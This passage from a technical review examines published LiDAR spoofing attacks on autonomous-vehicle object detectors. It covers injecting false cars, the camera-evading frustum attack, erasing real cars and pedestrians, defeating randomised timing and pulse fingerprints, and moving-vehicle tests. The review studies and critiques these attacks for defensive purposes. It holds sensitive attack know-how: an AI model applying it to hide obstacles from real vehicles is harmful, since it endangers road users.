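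A spoofing laser can imitate an occluded car more easily than a distant one. When the points recorded from a distant car are moved to 6 metres, they still span the car's full width of about 1.8 metres. That is 17 degrees, but Sun and colleagues' laser covered only 10. The visible part of an occluded car can be much narrower. One of their examples has 38 points and spans 4.92 degrees at 6 metres, and it fooled all three detectors.

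The patterns were inserted into nearly 15,000 KITTI scans, 5 to 8 metres ahead. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle at the target position with a confidence above its default threshold. This test is more lenient than the one in ATLAS because it required no minimum overlap between the detected box and a reference box. With more than 60 points, the success rate exceeded 80 per cent on each detector, and it levelled off at around 85 per cent above 80 points, although the paper elsewhere gives more than 95 per cent at the 200-point limit. Patterns from the 3D model worked about as well as those copied from KITTI, so an attacker doesn't need recordings of real cars.

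Sun and colleagues also inserted points from unoptimised laser spoofing. These did poorly against PointPillars and PointRCNN but much better against Apollo 5.0. Cao and colleagues had found that such points never fooled the earlier version of Apollo. The newer version may be easier to fool, but the better results could also be due to the extra points that Sun and colleagues could inject after improving the timing circuit and the lens.

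The patterns still succeeded around 70 per cent of the time when random scaling displaced their points by about 10 centimetres on average. The success rate fell faster against PointRCNN than against the other detectors, which Sun and colleagues read as a sign that detectors working on individual points are somewhat harder to fool.

More accurate detectors were easier to fool. Sun and colleagues attacked versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN saved at several stages of training, and attack success rose with average precision. They suggest that training makes detectors better at recognising sparse cars without teaching them about occlusion. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because a barely trained network detects few cars, real or fake. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in ATLAS by comparing separately designed, fully trained detectors. They found a similar tendency, which they linked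 to the practice of pasting extra vehicles into training scans.

### Lining up the fake with a real car

A camera offers some protection against an isolated fake, because the image shows an empty road where the LiDAR scan contains a car. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues applied Sun and colleagues' attack to detectors that combine both sensors. Three of the four detectors tested this way usually reported the fake less than 5 per cent of the time. The exception was EPNet, and nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

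The frustum attack gets around this protection by placing the false points in line with a real car. A camera records direction but not distance. For a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead, its position in the picture is

$$(u,v)=\left(f\frac{X}{Z},\ f\frac{Y}{Z}\right)$$

where f is the camera's focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves u and v unchanged. The box that the software draws around a car in the picture therefore corresponds to a wedge of space that widens with distance, called a frustum. False points anywhere in the wedge project into the same box, and the picture does show a car there. (The *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, despite its similar name, hides objects by disturbing points inside such a wedge.)

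Hallyburton and colleagues drew fake points at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a metre from side to side. This worked almost as well as copying occluded cars, so the attack didn't need a car-shaped pattern. In one example, they put 20 random points about 7 metres behind a car that was 25 metres away and had 238 true points. Frustum PointNet, a fusion detector, reported the car at the false position. It allows only one object per frustum, so it no longer detected the car at its true position.

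The main experiment used seven detectors and every car in KITTI's validation scans. For each car, Hallyburton and colleagues tried between 2 and 200 false points at distances from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it, about 75 million attacks in all. They tested the eighth system, Apollo, separately in a driving simulator.

| Detector | Sensors | Isolated fake just ahead | False object from the frustum attack |
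|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR | LiDAR | Usually succeeds with 60 or more points | Possible for nearly all targets at 15 to 60 m |
| Frustum PointNet, AVOD | LiDAR and camera | Generally below 5% | Possible for nearly all targets at 15 to 60 m |
| Frustum ConvNet | LiDAR and camera | Generally below 5% | Possible for nearly all targets at 15 to 40 m, fewer at 40 to 60 m |
| EPNet | LiDAR and camera | Often succeeds | Possible for nearly all targets at 15 to 60 m |
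| Apollo | LiDAR and camera | Not reported | Emergency braking in one simulated scene |

The attack could also make the real car disappear. For every detector in the KITTI experiment except EPNet, this was possible at 35 metres for half of the cars it detected without the attack.

An attack counts as "possible" if at least one combination of point count and distance worked, which is much easier to achieve than a high success rate with a single setting. If each of 100 settings worked 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work in 99.4 per cent of cases. Real settings aren't independent, but an attack that usually fails can still produce a figure near 100 per cent in this way. An attacker on the road can't try hundreds of settings on the same scan and keep the best. For nearly all the detectors, the smallest successful attack needed fewer than 20 points on average,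 but that figure also depends on choosing the setting after seeing the results.

With fixed settings, the attack's success rate generally rose with the distance to the target car. The rate was low when the false points were close to that car, because the detector then merged the two into one object. CARLO, an occlusion check designed by Sun and colleagues, almost never caught successful attacks.

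Driving software also tracks objects from scan to scan and rejects implausible jumps. To test whether false positions could get past this check, Hallyburton and colleagues moved 65 points slightly between scans. In a recorded intersection scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later. In a highway scene, five false positions over one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to close the gap. Each is a single example, but they show that the attacker doesn't have to defeat the tracker separately as long as the false car moves smoothly.

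### What insertion assumes about the laser

Inserting points into a recording tests how the detector responds once false points have reached it. These three studies give good evidence of a weakness there, particularly Sun and colleagues' tests with moved cars, in which the same sparse patterns fooled three quite different designs. The weakness would matter equally if the attacker edited the scan on the vehicle's computer. None of the detectors in these studies uses a range image alone, so the results don't directly cover range-view detectors.

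The evidence about lasers is much more limited. All three studies used a VLP-16 and essentially the same attack hardware, and Cao and Mao co-authored all three. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) object in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that earlier work considered only the VLP-16 and relied on attack capabilities that nobody had validated. Guesmi and Shafique note that newer sensors vary their pulse timing and mark their pulses, which makes it harder to inject a chosen pattern.

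Moving the attack from a 16-beam sensor to 64-beam recordings also hides a limit on how many rows the laser can reach. Cao and colleagues explain that both kinds of sensor take about the same time to scan a column, so a laser that can only just keep up with 16 firings per column can reach at most 16 of the 64 rows. Sun and colleagues limit their insertions to 200 points and 10 degrees, but they don't include this restriction on rows.

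The studies also differ in how they treat the true returns. Cao and colleagues appended the false points to the scan, so a beam could appear to hit both the false obstacle and the road behind it. Sun and colleagues moved each point onto a laser ray and applied occlusion. In the frustum example, the car's 238 true points remained in the scan alongside false ones behind it. A range image usually keeps only the nearest point in each pixel, so any of those false points that shared a pixel with the car would be discarded. The frustum attack might therefore work less well on a range-view detector when the false points lie behind the target, and better when they lie in front.

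Some of the inserted points came from real lasers. Sun and colleagues produced two controlled patterns in the laboratory, with 140 and 47 points, and added them to KITTI scans. Attacks using these patterns succeeded 87.7 per cent of the time against Apollo 5.0, 98.1 per cent against PointPillars and 74.9 per cent against PointRCNN. Hallyburton and colleagues aimed a laser over the roof of a real car at a stationary VLP-16 and moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther behind the car. They also tried this with the target car moving, but not with a moving sensor. None of the three studies tested aiming at a LiDAR on a passing vehicle while keeping the pulses synchronised.

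An attacker whose laser is strong enough to add enough points no longer needs the occlusion weakness. Sun and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 1,500 points. They argue that no detector could then tell the fake car from a real one, and that the attacked vehicle should brake.

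## A simulated benchmark of recent detectors under spoofing

The insertion studies attacked detectors that are now several years old, and each team chose its own false points. ATLAS, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, runs one set of simulated attacks on nine newer detectors. The more accurate detectors generally lost fewer real cars but reported more false ones. Zhang and colleagues blame the false cars on a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scenes, although they didn't retrain any detector without it.

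The benchmark uses 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's validation data. It includes twelve altered versions of these drives, six with a false car added and six with a real car's points removed. Zhang and colleagues used no laser hardware and list tests on real sensors as future work.

### Adding a false car

The software creates each false car by copying a labelled vehicle's returns from a Waymo scan, including the gaps where something blocked the view. It rotates the copy by up to 11 degrees and places it on the road 15 to 20 metres ahead, up to 3 metres to either side. The easy variants add 100 to 200 points, the medium ones 300 to 500 and the hard ones 500 to 1,000.

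In three variants, the false car keeps the same position relative to the attacked vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other three, it stays at one place in the world, like a parked car. For these, the software chooses the points' position p_end in the last scan of the attack and works out where the same points lie in each earlier scan k:

$$p_k=T_k^{-1}\,T_{end}\,p_{end}$$

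T_k converts the vehicle's coordinates at scan k into world coordinates. At 36 km/h the vehicle travels 31 metres during an attack, so a false car that ends up 17 metres ahead starts 48 metres ahead.

The software then merges the false car with the scan on ATLAS's grid of beams and horizontal angles. Nearer points hide those behind them, so the false car casts a shadow as a real one would. The rules also cover pulses with two true returns. If a pulse clips a branch at 12 metres and continues to a wall at 30 metres, a false point at 17 metres removes the wall's return but not the branch's.

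These rules compare false points with true ones, and the paper doesn't describe any step that limits each ray to one false point. On Waymo's main sensor, whose beams cover about 20 degrees, the back of a car fills roughly 700 rays at 17 metres and 90 at 48 metres. A hard false car is about as dense as a real one at the end of the attack, but at 48 metres it would put six to eleven points on each ray, more than a LiDAR would report. If the software doesn't remove the extra points, the distant false cars have unrealistically complete shapes, which may inflate the success rates for the world-fixed variants.

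### Removing a real car

For removal, the software picks a real vehicle, follows it from scan to scan, and deletes points in a sector centred on it. With the target at azimuth θ* and elevation φ*, the sector contains every point i for which

$$|\theta_i-\theta^*|\le\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad |\phi_i-\phi^*|\le 8^\circ$$

The six variants set the sector width α to 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 degrees and remove each point in the sector with a probability of 97, 100, 99, 98, 90 or 90 per cent respectively. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured these rates on a Hesai AT128 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). Their attack removed only 38 per cent of points at 60 degrees on a Hesai XT32, so ATLAS models the more vulnerable of the two sensors.

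The attack removes a smaller share of a car's points as the sector widens from 20 to 60 degrees. If a car has 500 points, the 20-degree attack leaves none of them, the 30-degree attack about five and the 60-degree attack about 50. The 10-degree sector can be too narrow to cover the target, because a 4.5-metre car seen from the side extends beyond it at any distance under 26 metres.

Real spoofing lasers sometimes fail to fire because they miss the sensor's pulse. ATLAS simulates this with a random draw whose odds depend on distance, but it excludes scans without an attack from the success rate. The removal rates therefore apply only to scans in which the laser fired.

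### What counts as a success

The software leaves 32 scans clean, attacks the next 32, and repeats. A drive of 200 scans therefore contains three attacks of 3.2 seconds each. Each injection variant has nearly 19,000 attacked scans but only about 585 separate false cars. Successive scans of the same false car give similar results, so a gap of one or two percentage points between detectors is weak evidence of a real difference.

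ATLAS uses an IoU threshold of 0.7 for both kinds of attack. An injection succeeds if any predicted box meets that threshold with the false car's box, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box meets it with the real car's box. Zhang and colleagues also count real cars that a detector misses without an attack as successful removals, which puts less accurate detectors at a disadvantage.

*ATLAS-nuScenes*, an anonymous release that applies the same twelve variants to nuScenes, lowers the IoU threshold to 0.3, so a 4-metre box can be off by 2.1 metres instead of 0.7 metres and still count as a match. The release has 1,219 attacked scans for each injection variant and 869 for each removal variant. Its documentation describes the easy false cars as the densest, the reverse of the Waymo version, so the difficulty levels may not be comparable.

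### Results for nine detectors

The table gives mAP at Waymo's Level 2 on unaltered scans, and ASR for the hard injections and three of the removal widths.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | False car moving with vehicle | False car fixed in world | Removal, 20° | Removal, 30° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus cameras | 68.6 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
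| PHiM | 1, in slices | 68.7 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

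(The paper's text gives PHiM 0.77 under 60-degree removal, but its table gives 0.74.)

None of these detectors takes only a range image as input. PHiM, Zhang and colleagues' earlier polar-coordinate detector, comes closest, but it projects its features onto a bird's-eye map. ATLAS already assigns each point to a ray, so producing range images for a detector such as RangeDet should take little extra work. Keeping only the nearest return in each pixel would also discard any surplus false points.

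Spoofing a false car at a fixed position in the world with 100 to 200 points succeeded in only 14 to 23 per cent of attacked scans. Sun and colleagues reported much higher rates with similar numbers of points because they placed their fakes closer, attacked older detectors and used a more lenient test.

The injections barely lower average precision. MSF-8f's mAP fell from 74.4 to 74.1 in the hardest world-fixed setting, although the attack succeeded in 54 per cent of attacked scans.

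Raising the confidence cut-off wouldn't filter out all the false cars. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of them scored above 0.7 (a figure caption gives a quarter). PHiM was an exception when the false car moved with the vehicle, with most scores below 0.4. Real cars that were still detected under a removal attack scored much lower than before. Even for PTT, which lost the fewest cars at most widths, the most common score fell by at least 0.59 at every width. A planner that ignored low-scoring boxes would therefore miss more real cars than the ASR implies.

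Camera images didn't help LoGoNet reject false cars. In the hardest setting, its ASR was 0.37, the same as DSVT's. By contrast, Hallyburton and colleagues had found that three of four camera-LiDAR detectors usually rejected an isolated fake. Zhang and colleagues point out that LoGoNet uses the images to enrich its LiDAR features and doesn't explicitly check whether the two sensors agree.

The 20-degree removal attack removes every point in the sector, and nearly every attempt succeeded. The 30-degree attack leaves one point in a hundred, which reduced PTT's ASR from 0.99 to 0.79. ATLAS treats the measured removal rate of 100 per cent as exact, so a laser that missed a few points might do noticeably worse than the 20-degree results suggest.

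### Why the two kinds of robustness pull apart

Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by ASR in each setting, then averaged the ranks separately for injection and removal. Detectors that did well against one kind of attack tended to do badly against the other (R² = 0.87, a correlation of about −0.93). Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that more accurate detectors were easier to fool with false cars.

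The scoring probably explains part of this relation. Both tests check whether the detector draws an accurate box around a car-like set of points, which counts as a failure in the injection test and a success in the removal test. Anything that makes a detector better at boxing incomplete cars will therefore improve its removal result and worsen its injection result. The hard false cars are also copies of real ones, with realistic shadows and, at close range, realistic density, so a detector that uses a single scan may have little basis for rejecting them. Measuring how often each detector boxes real cars with the same number of points at the same distance would show how much of the weakness is specific to false cars.

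The number of scans a detector combines also seems to affect its ASR more than its clean accuracy does. DSVT and MSF-8f have nearly the same clean mAP, but their ASRs in the hardest injection setting are 0.37 and 0.54. Extending CenterPoint from one scan to four raised its ASR from 0.32 to 0.45. MSF-8f was easier to fool than MSF-4f despite being slightly less accurate on clean scans. Among the four single-scan detectors without cameras, ASR did rise with accuracy, but only from 0.32 to 0.37.

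A false car that stays in one place for three seconds provides consistent evidence across scans, which could explain why combining scans makes it more convincing. The four multi-scan detectors aren't independent cases, though, because both versions of MSF and PTT refine boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes.

### How much the earlier scans count

Zhang and colleagues also followed the multi-scan detectors through the start and end of each attack. These are the approximate results for CenterPoint-4f under 40-degree removal:

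| Current scan | Three earlier scans | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| attacked | clean | 0.47 |
| attacked | attacked | 0.90 |
| clean | attacked | 0.15 |

They conclude that the detectors rely mainly on the current scan, and the gap between 0.47 and 0.15 supports this. PTT's ASR also dropped from about 0.85 to 0.10 as soon as the current scan was clean, even though its history still held 31 affected sets of boxes. But the paper understates the effect of attacking the earlier scans by calling it marginal, since keeping those scans clean nearly halved the attack's success rate, from 0.90 to 0.47.

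The design of these detectors helps explain why the current scan dominates. *MSF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) first proposes boxes for the current scan, then uses each box's estimated velocity to look for the same object in earlier scans. If the current scan yields no box for a car, the later stage cannot look for that car in earlier scans.

### Pasted objects as a suspected cause

Ground-truth sampling copies labelled objects from recorded scans and pastes them into other training scans, which gives the detector more examples to learn from. The survey *Advancements in Point Cloud Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2023) lists it among the most common ways to enlarge LiDAR training data. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) found that the method raised PointPillars' AP on trucks, buses and trailers by an average of 9.1 points. They also showed that plain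 pasting can put a trailer behind a wall that should hide it. Training then rewards the detector for finding an object the laser could not have reached.

Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors trained on scans with pasted cars learn to accept injected ones, because the two look much alike. Two other papers offer indirect support. In *Real-Aug*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained CenterPoint on nuScenes scans with pasted objects, and it found more bicycles but also reported more that didn't exist. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) reports that pasting made detectors trained on Waymo less accurate on cars in nuScenes scans, which suggests overfitting. Neither paper tested spoofing, and the bicycle result may not carry over to cars, for which Zhan and colleagues measured only a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of object voxels to background,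 compared with a 19-fold rise for bicycles.

Pasted cars also only partly resemble injected ones. A car that is simply pasted in may break the rules of occlusion, whereas ATLAS makes its false cars hide whatever is behind them. Training a detector to reject cars behind walls would do little against a false car in clear view.

All nine detectors were trained with pasted objects, so this method alone can't explain why some were easier to fool than others. *DSVT* (2023) describes pasting objects during every pass through the training data except the last. Zhang and colleagues don't compare detectors by how much pasting they used.

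### Latent Occupancy Tracking

The case for this cause rests on an experiment with Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), a module that Zhang and colleagues added to the front of PHiM. LOT scores how likely each cell is to contain an object, averages the scores over height, and divides the resulting map into angular sectors. It then forecasts each sector's map X from the sectors before it:

$$h_k=A\,h_{k-1}+B(X_k),\qquad \hat X_{t+1}=C(h_t)+D\,X_t$$

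h is a running summary of the sectors so far, and A, B, C and D are learned. LOT averages the forecast with the observed map, so a cell with an observed score of 0.2 and a forecast of 0.8 ends up at 0.5. It then drops cells with low scores before PHiM detects objects.

Zhang and colleagues trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested both on a fifth of the attacked scans. These are the ASRs:

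| Injection | PHiM | With LOT | Removal | PHiM | With LOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, easy | 0.064 | 0.099 | 10° | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Moving, medium | 0.189 | 0.209 | 20° | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Moving, hard | 0.282 | 0.275 | 30° | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Fixed, easy | 0.092 | 0.122 | 40° | 0.983 | 0.977 |
| Fixed, medium | 0.244 | 0.302 | 50° | 0.862 | 0.819 |
| Fixed, hard | 0.317 | 0.323 | 60° | 0.868 | 0.823 |

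LOT lowered the ASR at every removal width, though by only 0.0003 at 20 degrees. The largest reductions came at 50 and 60 degrees, where a tenth of the points remain. This is consistent with LOT's design, since it chooses which occupied cells to keep and a car with no points left has none. Against injection, LOT raised the ASR in five of six settings, and the average change across all six was an increase of 2.4 percentage points.

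Zhang and colleagues reason that LOT works within a single scan, so errors building up over time can't explain why injections became more successful. They take this as support for the pasting explanation. But the experiment didn't vary the amount of pasting, and ruling out one cause in PHiM leaves several others. LOT also raised clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so the two versions differ in both memory and general accuracy. LOT's scores come from training on labelled boxes, which would make it favour car-like points, including those copied from real cars. Because LOT forecasts from neighbouring sectors of the same scan, it can't use a false car's absence a tenth of a second earlier.

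In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues "trace" the weakness to pasted training objects, but that claim is too strong for this evidence. A direct test would train the same detector without pasting, with plain pasting, and with a method that handles occlusion, such as *Real3D-Aug* (Šebek, Pokorný and colleagues, 2022). Comparing the three at equal recall on real cars would separate the effect of pasting from that of general accuracy. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that correcting occlusion would not reduce accuracy much, since their two corrected versions scored 32.9 and 34.0 mAP on nuScenes, against 33.5 for plain pasting and 31.3 for no pasting.

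## Tests with real lasers, and protection built into the sensor

The removal rates in ATLAS come from tests in which researchers aimed a laser at a working sensor. The first such tests, in 2015, had a range of one metre. Ten years later, a roadside laser hid a pedestrian from a detector processing LiDAR data from a car driving at 60 km/h. Newer sensors vary or mark their pulses, which makes it very hard for an attacker to make a fake car appear in the data but has been less successful at stopping the removal of a real one.

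### From a false wall to thousands of chosen points

Petit and colleagues used delayed echoes to make an IBEO LUX 3 detect a wall that wasn't there, and then several copies of it. In 2017, Shin and colleagues attacked a VLP-16 but could control only about ten points. They also found that strong light hitting the sensor's curved glass at an angle produced false points in directions other than the attacker's, probably through refraction or reflection. A laser in the next lane might therefore be able to put false points straight ahead of the car.

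The number of points that attackers could reliably spoof rose to 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, all on the VLP-16. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) raised it to 4,200 and used two commercial sensors. Its attack created and hid objects, and it worked against three detectors.

In their 2023 study of nine sensors, Sato and colleagues injected between 6,100 and 8,000 points into a VLP-16 from 2 to 10 metres away, indoors and in daylight. The points covered more than 80 degrees, which is more than enough to copy a whole car just ahead, so this attacker no longer needs a detector that accepts sparse cars. Each point landed within roughly 10 centimetres of its intended distance, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan. In a range image, the fake car is a compact patch of shortened distances that moves nearer and farther as a block.

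Of the seven sensors in the injection tests, only the VLP-16 let the attacker choose the shape that the false points formed. The VLP-32c, also an older model, fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's wide beam reaches both receivers, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance.

The electromagnetic interference in *PhantomLiDAR* put more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16. The paper describes this as five times the best laser result at the same rotation speed. It gives that laser result as under 3,000 points, although Sato and colleagues had passed 6,000 on the same sensor model. At ten turns a second, a VLP-16 takes about 29,000 measurements per turn, so 16,000 points would be more than half the scan.

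Interference also shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres and hid an object from 5 metres away without precise aiming. It triggered the fault protection in two of the five sensors, which shut down until someone restarted them.

| Test | Sensor | Greatest distance | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues | IBEO LUX 3 | 1 m | laboratory | false wall beyond the attacker |
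| Shin and colleagues | VLP-16 | 5 m | laboratory | about 10 chosen points, too few to fool Apollo |
| Sun and colleagues | VLP-16 | 5 m | laboratory | 200 points; false cars when added to recordings |
| *PLA-LiDAR* | two commercial models | 15 m | attacker moving alongside | 4,200 points; false and hidden objects |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | nine models | 10 m | indoors and outdoors | over 6,000 points; five real cars hidden |
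| *PhantomLiDAR* | five commercial models | 5 m, for hiding an object | laboratory, with some moving tests | over 16,000 points; hidden object; shutdown |

Lasers can also mislead software other than detectors. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), for example, disrupted a robot's estimate of its own position during a long drive.

### How an attacker erases an object

The simplest method is to blind the receiver with strong, steady light. Shin and colleagues did this in 2017, but they hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, and for less than four seconds.

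*You Can't See Me* instead uses false echoes that the sensor discards as too close. In tests with a vehicle moving at no more than 5 km/h and within 10 metres, the attack removed 90 per cent of the target's points with a 92.7 per cent success rate. CPSecLab, a research group behind the attack, lists three detectors (Apollo, Autoware and PointPillars) and three camera-LiDAR models among the attack's targets. The University of Florida (2022) announced it as the first attack to make an autonomous vehicle's LiDAR delete obstacles. Shin and colleagues' metal plate test was earlier, but took place only in a laboratory.

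Both this attack and injection require the attacker to predict when the sensor will fire. Sato and colleagues' high-frequency removal attack doesn't. It floods the sensor with pulses that arrive more often than the sensor fires, so some false pulse turns up during every measurement. If r is the true distance in row i and column j, their model of the attack amounts to

$$r'_{ij}=\begin{cases}\xi_{ij} & \text{with probability } p_j\\ r_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \xi_{ij}\sim U(0,\,r_{max})$$

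Here ξ is a random distance, r_max is the largest distance the false pulses can produce, and p_j is the share of points the laser affects at that horizontal angle. On the VLP-16, p_j was close to 100 per cent in the middle of the attacked sector and fell towards its edges. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's PointPillars detector for more than ten seconds.

In a range image, discarded echoes leave a hole, while flooding leaves speckle. One pixel might hold 4 metres, the next 71 and the next nothing, because the sensor drops only false distances outside its valid range. ATLAS models removal by deleting points, so it doesn't include the speckle. This may matter little for a pillar detector, which receives the false points scattered over a large area. But a range-view network combines each pixel with its neighbours, so the speckle could also corrupt its features for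 real objects at the edge of the sector. Sato and colleagues tested voxel, pillar and point-based detectors but no range-view ones.

### Randomised timing

Many newer sensors vary when they fire each pulse, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. An attacker whose guess at the firing time is off by Δt misplaces the false point by cΔt/2. Sato and colleagues measured the variation in five sensors and found that it would give these errors standard deviations of 1.5 to 110 metres. Such errors spread the points of a false car along the laser rays.

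The researchers applied these errors to simulated cars up to 14 metres ahead to test whether detectors would still report the cars. The table gives the success rates against PointPillars, trained on five datasets. An attempt counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the intended car at all.

| Sensor imitated | Spread of error | KITTI | Waymo | Apollo | Lyft | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
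| VLP-16 | no randomisation | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Helios | 1.5 m | 2% | 26% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| L515 | 7.5 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Horizon | 26 m | 39% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| OS1-32 | 33 m | 47% | 12% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Pixell | 110 m | 60% | 36% | 1% | 96% | 100% |

Randomisation worked well for some detectors but not at all for the one trained on nuScenes, perhaps because enough false points still landed inside the car's outline for it to detect a car. The Pixell's errors spread points evenly over 382 metres, and a car 4.5 metres long takes up 1.2 per cent of that. By this rough calculation, about 24 of 2,000 false points would land inside the outline, and the nuScenes version detected cars that had been thinned to 10 random points. The scattered points may also have produced false objects in many places, one of which happened to overlap the target.

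Sato and colleagues recommend making the randomisation as large as possible, but their own results don't clearly support this. Against the KITTI version, the attack almost never worked with errors of 1.5 or 7.5 metres, but it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the largest errors. The sensors also differ in the shape of the error distribution, so the best amount of randomisation is still unknown.

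An attacker can erase a car without controlling the false distances, because almost any wrong values will work, whereas adding a car requires nearly the right distances in hundreds of pixels. The high-frequency attack removed about 80 per cent of the points in the attacked sector on the Livox Horizon, even though that sensor randomises its timing.

Randomisation reduced removal success at the detector level, where the rate was 35 per cent lower on average with the Helios than with the VLP-16. But this made no difference in a driving simulator, where Apollo drove towards a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the car, Apollo hit it in all ten trials at each distance with either sensor. The detector occasionally found the car during the attack, but not for long enough for Apollo to stop.

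### Pulse fingerprints, and an attack that gets past them

The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and varies the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches. A flood of false pulses will sometimes contain a matching pair by chance, and about 113 false points got through in Sato and colleagues' tests.

Those 113 points are very useful for injecting a false car but of little use for removing a real one. When the researchers thinned a false car to 100 random points, its success rate fell by only 3 per cent on average, because detectors accept sparse cars. A real car that loses 100 points usually still has plenty left, so fingerprinting reduced removal success by 63 per cent on average compared with the VLP-16, and Apollo had no collisions in the simulator. Training data also had opposite effects on the two attacks. Detectors trained on nuScenes and Lyft were easy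 to fool with false cars, but real cars were hard to hide from them. ATLAS later found the same trade-off between detectors.

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a sensor splits that power among N pulses, its range falls by a factor of about √N. Four pulses instead of one would cut a 120-metre range to 60 metres.

In their 2025 study, Sato and colleagues got past the existing fingerprints with an adaptive version of the attack. It concentrates the false pulses on the part of each turn when the sensor is scanning the target, which makes a chance match much more likely. The attacker needs to know roughly where the sensor is pointing, but not when each pulse will leave. In indoor tests, the original attack removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from two fingerprinted sensors. The adaptive version removed nearly all of them,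 as long as the sector was narrow:

| Sector width | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai AT128 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Hesai XT32 | 97% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

A wider sector gives the laser less time to cool, and attacking the XT32 requires more intense firing. If a car has 500 points, the 40-degree attack leaves about 10 on the AT128 and 210 on the XT32. A 20-degree sector is still 3.5 metres wide at 10 metres, enough to hide a pedestrian or the back of a car. Outdoors, the attack hid a real car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98 per cent of detection attempts over 15 seconds.

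### Attacks on a moving vehicle

Sato and colleagues then took the equipment to a private test road. They placed it 2 metres from the lane, with a pedestrian 10 metres from the equipment and also off the lane. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards them at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The system could track the sensor from about 110 metres away, while the earlier camera-based approach failed at 10 metres in their comparison.

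The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, counting every successful attack as a miss. The Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing, was tested against the original high-frequency attack, while the Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprints, was tested against the adaptive one. The tests also used a different detector for each sensor.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
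|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon results, the attack kept the pedestrian hidden almost without interruption until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

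The AT128 results are convincing only beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, and in the last 10 metres it did better under attack than without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results near the pedestrian to their equipment sometimes failing to pick up the sensor's signal, which they think is fixable. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 40 metres has 20 metres to spare, or 1.2 seconds at 60 km/h. The samples are also small, since four runs at ten scans a second give only about two dozen scans for each 10-metre stretch.

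Injection also worked at 60 km/h against the older VLP-32c. A false wall fixed in front of the car averaged about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres, but only 248 at 50 to 60 metres.

In the last experiment, Autoware, an open-source driving system, controlled an experimental vehicle. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under the removal attack it drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h. When the researchers injected a wall instead, the vehicle braked to a stop from 15 km/h and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Autoware detected objects here by grouping nearby points, not with a neural network. The faster tests used a human driver, so none of these experiments tested the attack against driving software at those speeds, though it is reasonable to expect it to work.

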